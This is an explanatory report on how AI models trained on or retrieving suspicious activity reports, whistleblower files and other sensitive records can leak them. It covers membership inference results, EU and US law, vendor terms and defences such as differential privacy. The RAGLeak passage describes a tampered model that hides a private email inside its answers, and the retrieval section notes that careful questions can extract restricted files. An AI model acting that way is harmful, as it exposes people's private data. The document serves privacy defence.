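Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned models on news texts and compared each one with the public model it started from to identify the training texts. They tested Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, and GPT-2, which is much smaller. After full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, they identified 98.1% of the training texts for Llama-2-7B while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other texts. They identified 4.3% after fine-tuning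 with LoRA, which takes less computation because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. For GPT-2, they identified 33.1% after full fine-tuning and 0.1% with LoRA, which is no better than guessing.

LoRA protects some kinds of text better than others. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of texts outside the training data caught 9.4% of the encyclopaedia passages that Llama-2-7B had learned through LoRA, but 46.7% of the short news items.

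Tests on medical text have given equally mixed results. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that, at the same 1% error rate, several older tests caught fewer than 5% of the healthcare texts used to fine-tune models of about three billion parameters. On a second medical dataset, some caught about 41%. The low figures may partly reflect weak tests, since Ilić and colleagues caught many more texts than older tests did in most of their comparisons.

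Evidence on extraction from fine-tuned models is weaker. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to classify about 30,000 synthetic financial documents containing names that were irrelevant to the categories. Given the text just before each name, the fine-tuned model completed 3,601 names. But the original model had completed 3,402 before fine-tuning, so it could probably guess most of them from the context. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes tests that control for cues in the context.

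For the hospital reports, the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name. The original model then gave 25 correct answers and the fine-tuned models averaged 46, but both covered only about 15 different names. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model repeat a few names more often without exposing many new patients.

Further training does not reliably remove what a model has memorised. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on a company's emails and then trained it to follow instructions, as a developer might before releasing a product. They could still extract most of the personal data they had extracted before the instruction training. They suggest that this training partly overwrites email addresses but leaves short, arbitrary number strings intact. If they are right, account and identity numbers would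 be among the last data to disappear. Firms can reduce the risk with differential privacy during training or unlearning afterwards, though both have drawbacks.

### Records in tables

Fraud detectors mostly work on tables of payments and customers. Some recent models for tables, called tabular foundation models, come already trained. The user gives them labelled records as examples, and they predict the label of a new record without changing their parameters.

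Researchers can still work out who is among the examples. In *TabPATE* (2026), testers who could see the model's probabilities or labels and add their own records to the examples identified 75.4% of the real records on average, while wrongly flagging 1% of others. A bank's customers can already add some records, because every payment they make goes into the bank's data. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026), the most exposed individual records were highly vulnerable in tests on health data. An average offers little reassurance about a SAR, because it could hide one customer who is easy to recognise.

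Single records leave only weak traces when a developer uses them in the initial training of a tabular foundation model, according to *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). By combining many signals, however, the researchers could recognise entire datasets almost perfectly in one model trained on real tables. The test mostly failed on models trained only on synthetic tables, unless those models were trained on very few different datasets.

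Synthetic data can reveal information about the real records used to train its generator. In *MIA-EPT* (2025), researchers recognised many of the original records by studying only the synthetic ones. A bank that replaces its case files with synthetic copies should test the copies for this leakage before sharing them.

The table below shows what a positive result would mean at the bank in the earlier example, where 1% of customers are in the training data, if the tests did as well there as in the experiments. None of the experiments used SARs, so the last column is only an illustration.

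| Model and data | Members caught | Others wrongly flagged | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, documents that appeared once (Banaei and colleagues) | 3.8% | 1% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, papers that appeared eight times (Banaei and colleagues) | 79% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-2-7B, news texts, LoRA (Ilić and colleagues) | 4.3% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B, news texts, full fine-tuning (Ilić and colleagues) | 98.1% | 0.1% | 91% |
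| Tabular models, tester can add records (*TabPATE*) | 75.4% | 1% | 43% |

The LoRA test catches far fewer records than the test on papers that appeared eight times, but its positive results are almost as reliable because it wrongly flags a tenth as many people.

### Leaks that need no training

Retrieval can leak a sensitive record even if the model hasn't memorised it. Suppose a bank gives branch staff an assistant that searches all of the bank's files, including SARs. A clerk asks whether the café owner qualifies for a loan, the software retrieves a SAR, and the answer mentions it. This leaks the report's text without any statistical analysis, rather than only a 50% chance that a report exists.

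Software can retrieve more private data than its answer needs. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes software that, when asked for the dates of a golf championship, retrieved an email containing the dates along with postal and email addresses and several phone numbers. The normal answer gave only the dates. A model that had been tampered with in advance included a disguised version of the whole email in its output, from which the researchers could recover most of the private details.

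Membership inference also applies to retrieval. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) lists it alongside the extraction of documents from the database. If the assistant reads only the files of reported customers, signs that it has a file on the café owner reveal that the owner was reported, as surely as a positive membership test on the SAR-drafting model would.

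A retrieval assistant with loose permissions probably puts a single report at greater risk than a large model trained on it once. Retrieval is easier to fix, because the bank can check each user's permissions before a search and delete files from the database. It cannot easily restrict access to traces of the report spread through a model's parameters, or delete them. Sharing the model, for example with other banks, also shares those traces.

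Prompts leak in a simpler way. An investigator who pastes a whistleblower's report into an outside service has disclosed it to the vendor, whatever the vendor does next. If the vendor logs the conversation, its staff or an intruder may be able to read the report word for word.

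## Which sensitive records may lawfully be used for training?

Secrecy rules control who may learn what a compliance record contains. Data protection rules also control what a firm does with the record internally. A bank that trains a model on its own suspicious activity reports and never lets outsiders use the model may therefore have no problem under US secrecy rules but a serious one under EU data protection law.

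### What US law keeps secret about a SAR

Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR) or any information that would reveal whether one exists. Banks may not even tell customers that no report was filed, because a refusal to answer would then suggest that one had been. The ban is meant to prevent tip-offs. *Regulators Clarify* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a person who learns of a report may destroy evidence, move money or flee.

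The facts behind a suspicious activity report (SAR) are not secret in the same way as the report itself. FinCEN's guidance *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (September 2025) lists material that banks may typically share with other banks, including foreign ones. It covers payment details with names and account numbers, records of cash deposits, due diligence research, alerts, and technical data such as internet addresses. Analysts' working papers do not qualify if they bear on the decision to report, for example by judging whether the activity is suspicious. The bank must remove anything that would reveal a SAR.

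The café owner's bank could therefore send another bank the dates and amounts of her eleven deposits, along with the alert. An experienced compliance officer would probably guess that the first bank had reported her. FinCEN accepts this, because underlying facts do not become secret just because someone could deduce a report from them. In September 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators applied the same principle to conversations with customers. Banks may discuss suspicious transactions and account closures as long as they do not disclose a SAR, according to National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications* (2026).

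The 2025 guidance interprets only the Bank Secrecy Act, so US privacy laws and foreign law still apply. It also concerns sharing outside Section 314(b), which protects banks from lawsuits, so a bank that relied on the guidance alone to pool training data would not have that protection. Even for sharing under Section 314(b), the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, wants Congress to write FinCEN's reading on fraud into law, according to American Banker.

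### A model trained on SAR labels

Suppose a bank has a table with one row for each customer. Most columns describe payments and the customer's business, and the last one records whether the bank has filed a SAR. The bank could typically share the other columns, but it may not share the last one, even for customers marked "no", because that would reveal that no SAR exists.

Training a model inside the bank does not disclose the column to anyone outside. FinCEN's guidance does not mention AI training, and the rule it interprets is about disclosure. The difficulty starts if the bank shares the model, for example with nine other banks. The bank could argue that the model contains only general patterns, and that guessing from a high score that a report was filed is no different from guessing it from deposit records.

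The stronger argument is that SAR confidentiality covers a model trained on SAR labels. FinCEN tolerates inferences drawn from documents that a bank produces in the ordinary course of business, but parameters fitted to SAR labels are not that kind of document. If membership inference can show that a particular customer was among those reported, the model contains information that would reveal a SAR. The guidance leaves the question open, so a cautious bank would treat such a model as confidential.

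Several banks could probably avoid this problem by using confirmed fraud, rather than SARs, as the labels for a shared model, because a forged cheque is an underlying fact. Money laundering seldom produces evidence this clear. Labels greatly improved detection in Project Hertha, so SAR secrecy probably hampers a shared laundering detector much more than a shared fraud detector. Banking groups face fewer limits on sharing, because older guidance allows a bank to share SARs with its head office and certain US affiliates.

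In *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (Law360, 2024), the law firm Jenner & Block says banks may use vendors' AI to prepare suspicious activity reports (SARs) but remain responsible for keeping them confidential. The firm advises banks to find out where the vendor stores the data, who has access, how it separates one client's data from another's, and whether it could use the data to train other models or serve other customers. Reusing the data in these ways would be the hardest arrangement to defend, because a model fine-tuned on one bank's SAR narratives could reveal them to staff at another.

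### Legal bases for training in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of personal data, so it applies to training even if no record leaves the firm. A firm needs one of six legal bases for each use. Under purpose limitation, it must also collect data for a specific purpose and may not reuse the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. A bank that already monitors payments for laundering stays close to the original purpose if it uses them to train a laundering detector, but not if it uses them to train a model that predicts which customers will buy a mortgage.

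Roussos and Hajduk (2025), in *Harnessing AI for AML/CFT*, examined whether each legal basis could support training a laundering detector.

| Legal basis | Roussos and Hajduk's assessment |
|---|---|
| Consent | Impractical to get from everyone, and people can withdraw it after training |
| Contract | The bank can provide an account without training a model |
| Vital interests | Covers threats to life and health |
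| Public task | Mainly for public bodies, and most banks are private |
| Legal obligation | Weak, because no law requires banks to use AI |
| Legitimate interest | Possible, if the bank passes a three-part test |

The law requires banks to check their customers and monitor transactions, and Roussos and Hajduk accept that this legal obligation can justify processing data for those purposes. They argue that training AI is different because banks choose to use AI to save time and staff. For legal obligation to justify training, a law would have to require AI explicitly or impose a duty that banks could not fulfil without it.

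This standard may be too strict, since no law tells banks to use a particular threshold rule either, yet running one is plainly part of meeting the duty to monitor. Even under a looser standard, legal obligation is a weak basis for training. A bank would have to show that it could not monitor adequately without a model trained on customers' records, and few banks could show that today. Nonnemann writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that large institutions can no longer realistically review every transaction by hand. That shows they need automation, but hand-written rules are automated too.

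### Testing legitimate interest

To rely on legitimate interest, a firm must show that its interest is lawful, real and precisely defined, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights do not override it. *A Tempting Shortcut* (European Law Blog, 2026) emphasises that the firm carries the burden of proof at every step. The first step is easy for a bank because the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation recognises the fight against money laundering as an important public interest.

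The second step depends on which data the bank uses. Roussos and Hajduk argue that a detector needs personal data to work fully. Project Hertha's findings support this for labels, but the payment operator's model did reasonably well without names or addresses. A bank could therefore probably justify using payments and outcomes more easily than names. It would still need a legal basis if it replaced names with codes, because records that the bank can link back to customers remain personal data.

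The last step is the hardest. Customers expect their bank to look for money laundering, but Roussos and Hajduk doubt that they expect their data to be used for training. Customers are less likely to expect this for data from public registers than for details they gave when opening an account. A wrong alert can get someone's account frozen, and the bank may be unable to explain why. Roussos and Hajduk therefore recommend safeguards such as masking personal data and differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect what the model reveals. They also suggest a waiting period before training and a right to opt out that goes beyond what the GDPR requires.

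The broader opt-out would work badly for fraud and laundering detection. If 20 of a bank's 60 confirmed launderers had opted out when they opened their accounts, the bank would lose a third of its scarcest training examples. The GDPR already lets people object when a firm relies on legitimate interest, but the firm may refuse if it has compelling grounds. This right protects customers without letting every launderer withdraw from training.

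### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to name legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the change is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and must then negotiate with the Council. Changes to the AI Act from the same package have been in force since July 2026.

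The Council's Article 88 bis would let firms use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, accepted in 2024 that this was possible in some cases. In February 2026, the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor said the clause was unnecessary, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026). *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, welcomes the clause, arguing that legal uncertainty has held back AI development in Europe.

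The privacy group noyb argues that the Council's proposal would let companies using AI presume that their interest overrides people's rights, whatever their purpose, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). This seems to overstate the proposal. Under Article 88 bis, developing AI is not a legitimate interest in itself, and a firm must still explain why it needs the data, according to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI* (2026). European Law Blog raises the narrower concern that approving AI in general terms could influence how firms and regulators judge the rest of the legitimate interest test.

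The clause would help banks less than other AI developers, because a bank can already show a good reason for catching launderers. The right to object matters more to banks. The Commission proposed making that right unconditional, which would have let launderers keep their records out of training. TecnoAndroid reports that the Council returned to the ordinary right.

According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would also keep the current definition of personal data. Its proposed Article 25a would explain when coded data are personal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same data can be personal for the firm that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. A vendor that processes data on a bank's behalf is in the same position as the bank, so coded records sent to the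 vendor would still fall under the GDPR. A payment operator like the one in Project Hertha might have a better case that its coded data are not personal, unless the pattern of payments was enough to identify people.

### When a suspicion counts as criminal-offence data

Roussos and Hajduk's analysis mostly concerns ordinary customer data, but a label showing that a bank suspected someone of laundering is more sensitive. Article 10 of the GDPR allows a private firm to process data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, so legitimate interest is not enough by itself.

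The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, will provide this authorisation to the extent strictly necessary to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Nonnemann notes that the regulation applies from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks must rely on existing EU and national law.

Firms that process criminal-offence data under Article 76 must distinguish between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions, which implies that an allegation can itself be criminal-offence data. A training set that labels every reported customer as a criminal would not make this distinction. Recording each category separately would be a legal safeguard and would also make the labels more accurate.

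Article 76 also requires the data to be accurate and up to date, which is difficult because banks seldom learn what became of their reports. A bank might keep training on a suspicion that the police dismissed years ago. Firms must tell customers that they may process such data, keep it highly secure, and avoid biased and discriminatory decisions based on it. They may not use data processed under the regulation for commercial purposes.

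### Does Article 76 exclude past suspicion reports?

If a firm makes decisions using automated systems or AI, Article 76 also requires that those systems process only data the firm obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which covers customer due diligence. Due diligence involves monitoring what customers do as well as collecting identity documents, so the café owner's deposits should qualify.

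A past suspicion report probably does not meet the condition, because the duty to report comes from Article 69, which is outside Chapter III, and the bank writes the report after analysing due diligence data. A risk model that used "previously reported" as an input would therefore probably break the condition.

It is less clear whether the condition also covers training. On a narrow reading, it applies only to data that a system uses when it assesses a customer, so a model trained on old reports would comply because it no longer takes them as input. On a broad reading, it also covers training data. The narrow reading fits the wording better, since the condition concerns systems that produce decisions. The broad reading would stop a bank from evading the condition by training a model on data that it may not use as input.

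Article 76 also lets customers ask for an explanation of an AI-assisted decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report. The lawmakers evidently expected AI to play some part in reporting, but the exception does not settle whether they intended earlier reports to serve as training data.

The condition covers decisions from any process involving AI, so adding human approval would not avoid it. A bank could reduce the risk by training on labels from its monitoring instead of its reports. For example, an investigator might record that the deposits do not fit the café's stated business. This finding arguably belongs to due diligence, but regulators could still reject a label that merely renames the reporting decision. Information from another bank would raise the same question, because the bank training the model did not obtain it through its own due diligence.

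### When the model itself is personal data

The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 addresses a separate question, whether the GDPR applies to a model after training. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use. Roussos and Hajduk describe this as a high threshold that depends on how the developer prepared the data and trained the model.

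If the model is not anonymous, the bank needs a legal basis to store it, use it or send it to another firm. If it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, but it did apply to the training and applies to any customer data the bank enters later.

A SAR-drafting model could easily fail this anonymity test, especially after full fine-tuning, because inferring that someone's records were in the training data (membership inference) could be enough to reveal that the bank had reported them. A fraud detector trained on every customer has a better chance of being anonymous.

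### Whistleblowers, staff, lawyers and logs

The law protects whistleblowers better than the subjects of SARs against deductions from shared information. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets only authorised staff learn a reporter's identity without the reporter's explicit consent, with limited exceptions such as court proceedings. The same rule covers information from which others could work out who the reporter is. FinCEN, by contrast, lets banks share facts from which a reader could deduce that a SAR exists.

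If the employer trains a model on the purchasing employee's report, removing her name would not be enough, because details such as the date, the supplier and the office layout could identify her to her manager. The employer could limit the model to the staff who handle reports, but a general company assistant trained on those reports would be hard to justify. The directive also requires employers to keep reports no longer than necessary, which conflicts with storing them indefinitely as training data. In the United States, listed companies must let employees raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously, so a model that revealed who raised a concern could undermine that duty too.

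Fewer special rules usually apply to files from other staff investigations, but consent is a poor legal basis for training on them because employees may feel unable to refuse their employer. A firm would probably have to rely on legitimate interest instead. It would struggle to show that training is necessary, because such cases are too few and varied to produce a useful statistical model, and a retrieval system can search the files without training on them. If the files allege a crime, the rules on criminal-offence data may also apply.

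Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, but in the United States, voluntarily disclosing them to an outsider can end that protection. Sharing them with a vendor does not necessarily end it, especially if the vendor helps the lawyer and must keep the documents confidential. A firm that let a vendor train a shared model on its lawyers' advice would have a much weaker claim to confidentiality. A model open to all staff would also spread the advice beyond the people who needed it.

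Security logs are the easiest of these records to use lawfully. The GDPR's recitals treat network security as a legitimate interest where the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate, and FinCEN's list of shareable data includes internet addresses, locations and device numbers. The legal duty to protect systems is a weaker basis for training, and Roussos and Hajduk note that similar arguments apply in cybersecurity law. Logs still reveal when employees work and which websites they visit. A firm that trained an intrusion detector on them could not simply reuse it to rate staff performance, because that is a different purpose.

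### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can make a firm delete a model as well as the data behind it. In 2021, a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and algorithms developed from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years.

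The FTC has no such authority over banks, which have their own regulators. A bank that reveals a SAR risks civil penalties and lawsuits, as National Law Review notes, and the employee responsible may lose their job.

In the EU, a data protection authority can fine a firm, restrict its processing or order it to erase data. Under Opinion 28/2024, an authority may order the deletion of the whole training set or the model itself if the unlawful part cannot be erased on its own. A bank could then lose a detector it relies on to meet its duty to monitor transactions. Deleting one customer's record from the database would not remove what the model learned from it, and Roussos and Hajduk doubt that people can effectively exercise their right to erasure after training.

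The Board expects a firm that deploys another company's model to make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. A bank that buys a model would therefore need to ask its vendor where the training records came from, including whether they came from the vendor's other clients.

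## How can a firm limit what a model learns and keeps?

Deleting a whole model because of one unlawful record is expensive, so most controls apply earlier. They limit which records reach the training data, what those records contain, what a vendor may do with them and who can search them. Differential privacy and federated learning change how the model is trained, and unlearning is meant to remove a record afterwards.

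### Classifying records

The simplest control is to keep a record out of the training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends sorting data by sensitivity and matching access and encryption to each class. It also recommends generally classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input. Under that rule, a model's draft SARs need the same protection as the SARs it learned from.

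A firm can turn its classification into an exclusion list that training software checks before loading a file. The café owner's bank might list SARs, the column that records whether it filed one, working papers about whether to file, whistleblowing reports and legal advice.

The list only covers the places where people expect to find secrets. If an analyst writes "reported 4 March, do not contact" in the ordinary customer notes, the secret still ends up in the training data. A harmless-looking column can also reveal a secret. If the bank raises a customer's risk rating to "high" on the day it files a SAR, the date of the change reveals the report.

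An auditor can check which file the bank trained on. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only log of where data came from and who changed it, along with hashes, which are short codes that change if the file is altered. A matching hash shows that the bank trained on the approved file, but that file may still contain SARs. The auditor could check for them by reading a random sample. If 300 records contained none, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the records contain SARs, but in a set of 200,000 that could still mean almost 2,000 records. It would take less work to put a SAR about an invented customer into the case system and search the next training file for that name.

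### Redaction and tokenisation

Redaction deletes identifying details. Tokenisation replaces them with codes, so the wholesaler Marlowe Tiles becomes "Company 4471" in every record, and the bank keeps the key elsewhere. A model can still learn that thirty cafés pay the same company. The NSA and its partners also recommend masking, where possible, which replaces real values with realistic false ones while keeping the overall distribution of the data. Using pseudonyms may reduce detection only slightly, since the payment operator's model in Project Hertha worked reasonably well with them.

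Redaction software misses some names. If it finds 99% of the names in 2,000 narratives that contain 15 names each, it leaves 300 behind. These are probably the unusual names, which models tend to memorise most. Even removing every name may not be enough, because a phrase such as "the only Portuguese café on the harbour" identifies the owner to anyone who lives nearby.

Codes can also be easy to reverse. Suppose the bank computes each code from an eight-digit account number with a public formula. There are only 100 million such numbers, so an ordinary computer can run the formula on all of them and match the results to the codes. Adding a secret key to the formula prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

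An auditor can insert invented names, including rare and misspelled ones, into copies of the narratives and count how many remain after redaction. The auditor can then give fifty redacted narratives to a colleague who has access to the customer database and ask who each one is about. A bank's redaction could remove all the invented names and still leave enough detail for the colleague to identify customers.

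### What providers promise about training and retention

Many firms send records to an outside model, so they depend on a contract with the provider. Providers make separate promises about training on the data and about keeping it.

The major providers' business terms exclude training on customer data by default. Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms say that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services," according to a copy from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI says of its business products, "We do not train our models on your data by default."

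One administrator's setting can undo this protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let a customer switch on a "Development Partner Mode" that allows Anthropic to train on what the customer submits. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also exclude consumer products, which have their own terms, so an analyst who pastes a SAR into a personal account is not covered by the employer's contract. In the SANS survey, 43% of security practitioners used AI outside any defined workflow.

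By default, OpenAI deletes what customers send through its API, the connection that firms' own software uses, after 30 days, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*. With OpenAI's prior approval, eligible customers can have zero data retention, meaning that OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

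In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days because some misuse shows up only across many requests. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models on those terms. In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention until a new system was ready.

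Anthropic began releasing that system in late November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers must still keep the data for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud storage with their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, it alerts the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot open the transcript. OpenAI is testing a similar design. This matters to compliance and security teams because their case files describe fraud and malware and may well trigger such scans.

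The 30-day rule applies by default. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, it applies even when a customer reaches the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The *Service Specific Terms* also override any earlier zero-retention agreement for these models. A bank with such an agreement could lose its protection by upgrading to a newer model, so it should get any exception in writing. The temporary exception covers a customer's own internal applications. If the bank uses the model inside a vendor's case-management product, it needs to ask whether the vendor has an exception too.

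A provider that retains no prompts may still keep other records. Willing suggests asking whether it keeps logs, metadata or safety signals, whether anyone can see the content, and which countries' authorities can access the servers.

An auditor can check the contract version in force, the account settings, the model named in each request log and whether staff can reach consumer accounts from work computers. Checking that the provider did not train on the data is much harder. The auditor could plant a unique phrase and test later models for it, but one passage may leave no detectable trace in a large model. The firm therefore relies mainly on the contract, outside audits of the provider and the provider's fear of being caught to enforce the no-training promise.

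### Separate models for each client

A vendor that serves ten banks can fine-tune a separate model for each, so that one bank's SAR narratives cannot appear in another's drafts. With LoRA, the vendor can use one shared base model and store a small set of added parameters for each bank. Model providers offer this separation in their own fine-tuning services. Under Anthropic's terms, the training examples are the customer's content, and OpenAI reserves each fine-tuned model for the customer that made it, according to ConductAtlas.

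Giving each client a separate model does not protect a record from the bank's own staff, who all query the same model. Information still crosses between clients if the vendor uses every client's cases to adjust its alert thresholds or standard prompts. Separation also means that small banks lose the benefit of other banks' confirmed cases.

To test whether a vendor keeps its clients' data separate, an auditor can ask for a list of training jobs that shows the data and starting model for each. If one bank agrees, the vendor could also add an invented case to that bank's training data in a test environment, repeat it a dozen times so that the model memorises it, and check other clients' models for traces of it.

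### Retrieval that checks the user's permissions

With retrieval, a firm can avoid training on sensitive files. When a branch clerk asks about the café owner, the software first looks up which documents the clerk may open, then searches only those and passes the results to the model. If the software instead searches everything and tells the model not to mention restricted files, those files are already in the model's input, and a carefully worded question may draw out their contents.

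The check must use the clerk's own permissions, because an assistant that searches under a general account with access to every file will bypass it. Permissions can also be out of date. If the search index copies them once a week, an investigator who changes jobs on Monday may still be able to search cases from the old job until Sunday.

Even a refusal can tip someone off, because a clerk who reads "You do not have permission to view two files on this customer" learns that the files exist. An investigator who lawfully retrieves a SAR may also expose its contents by asking for a summary and saving it in a shared folder. The NSA's rule that output be classified at the level of the input would keep the summary restricted, but only if the software applies the label automatically.

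An auditor can test this control more thoroughly than the others because every search can leave a log entry. Software can check every retrieved document, not just a sample, against the permissions of the person who asked. The auditor can also create two fictitious customers, one with a restricted case file and one without, and ask about both from a clerk's account. The answers should give no hint of which customer has the file.

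### Differential privacy

Redaction depends on somebody recognising which details are identifying. Differential privacy instead limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, whatever the record contains.

The definition relies on randomness in training, which means that the same data can produce many slightly different models. Let M be the training procedure. Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one of them contains the café owner's record. Training satisfies pure differential privacy with the parameter epsilon (ε) if, for every set S of possible results,

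Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here e is about 2.718. If epsilon is 0, the record makes no difference to the result. If epsilon is 1, no result can be more than 2.718 times as likely with the record as without it.

This limits how much membership inference can reveal. In the earlier example, a bank has reported 1% of its customers and trained a model only on them. Before any test, the odds that the café owner is among them are 1 to 99. At epsilon 1, seeing the model can raise the odds to at most 2.718 to 99, a chance of about 2.7%. At epsilon 8, it can raise them to 2,981 to 99, a chance of about 97%, which is almost no protection. The earlier test that raised the chance from 1% to about 50% multiplied the odds by 100, so it could not do that against a model trained with epsilon 1.

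The guarantee covers one record, and a bank may have several about the same person. If it filed four reports on the café owner and protects each with epsilon 1, her overall protection is only epsilon 4, and the ceiling rises to about 36%. Similarly, if the purchasing manager knows that one of five colleagues reported her, replacing one suspect's report with another's changes two records, so at epsilon 1 her estimate of the chance that a particular colleague reported her can rise from 20% to about 65%.

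Differential privacy is also designed to let a model learn general patterns. A model trained with a very small epsilon may still give the café owner a high score because many launderers make cash deposits like hers. Anyone who sees the score learns that her deposits look suspicious, which is different from learning that the bank reported her.

### How private training works

The usual method changes ordinary training in four steps, which the software repeats many times.

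1. The software picks a random batch of records and works out separately how each one would adjust the model's parameters.
2. It clips each adjustment to a maximum length. If the limit is 1 and an unusual SAR narrative would produce an adjustment of length 12, the software shrinks it to 1. An adjustment of 0.4 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the adjustments and adds random noise, scaled to the clipping limit, before it changes the parameters. The noise can hide whether any one record was in the batch.
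4. It records how much privacy the step used up and stops when the total reaches the limit that the firm set in advance.

In the simplest accounting, the epsilons of successive training steps add up. Better methods give a lower total, partly because they use the fact that each record is absent from most batches. A bank must also track the total across models. Twelve monthly models trained on the same records at epsilon 1 could together amount to epsilon 12 for someone who kept all twelve.

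This method gives a slightly weaker guarantee than pure differential privacy. It adds a second number, delta, which allows for a small probability that the epsilon limit fails. Delta needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 1,000 reported customers, a procedure that published one random customer's whole file could have a delta of about 1 in 1,000 and still seriously harm that customer.

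An auditor can recompute epsilon from the batch size, the amount of noise and the number of steps, and check that the code clips each record separately. A membership test can also show that a firm's claimed epsilon is too low. If the test identifies 10% of training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other records, the ratio of 100 means that epsilon is at least about 4.6, ignoring delta. A failed test proves much less, because a stronger test might succeed.

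### The cost for rare cases

The NSA and its partners warn that protecting a model against membership inference reduces its accuracy. The loss is worst for rare cases, which compliance models are built to find. This is partly because the protection, by definition, limits the influence of each record. If a laundering method has only six examples, that also limits what the model can learn from all six.

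Suppose training without those examples has a 1% chance of producing a model that recognises the method. The last column below shows the highest chance the definition allows once the bank includes them.

| Epsilon | Highest chance that the café owner was reported (starting at 1%) | Highest chance that the model recognises the method (starting at 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 20% |
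| 1 | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 97% | nearly 100% |

At epsilon 0.1, the six examples would make little difference to the model. At epsilon 1, the definition allows the model to learn from them, but the noise may still prevent it. Suppose the bank trains on a million customers for 1,000 steps, with 1,000 customers in each batch, so that each customer appears about once. Clipping limits each record's push on the model to 1, and the noise in each direction is typically about 1 per step. The six records can push the model by at most 6 in total, while the noise over 1,000 steps adds up to about 32 and would usually hide their effect. The 60 confirmed launderers together can push it by up to 60, so the model may learn what they have in common but miss the rarer methods.

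Experiments on other kinds of data show the same pattern. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that private training reduced accuracy much more for groups with few examples than for common ones. Overall accuracy can hide this loss. If 0.1% of customers were criminals, a laundering detector that flagged no one would still be right about 99.9% of customers.

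Fraud teams often compensate for rare cases by training the model on each one many times. With differentially private training, this increases the influence of the people who most need protection, so the bank must either accept a higher epsilon for them or add more noise. Differential privacy is therefore easier to justify for a fraud detector with thousands of confirmed cases than for a laundering detector with 60. For a model that learns from a few dozen whistleblowing reports, an epsilon low enough to protect the reporters would probably prevent it from learning anything useful.

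### Federated learning

Banks can address the shortage of cases by pooling their data. In Singapore, five banks have begun pooling transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). Federated learning gives banks some of the same benefit without moving raw records. One of the method's main attractions, according to FinRegLab's *FAQ Federated Machine Learning in Anti Financial Crime Processes* (2020), is that it gives a model more confirmed cases to learn from.

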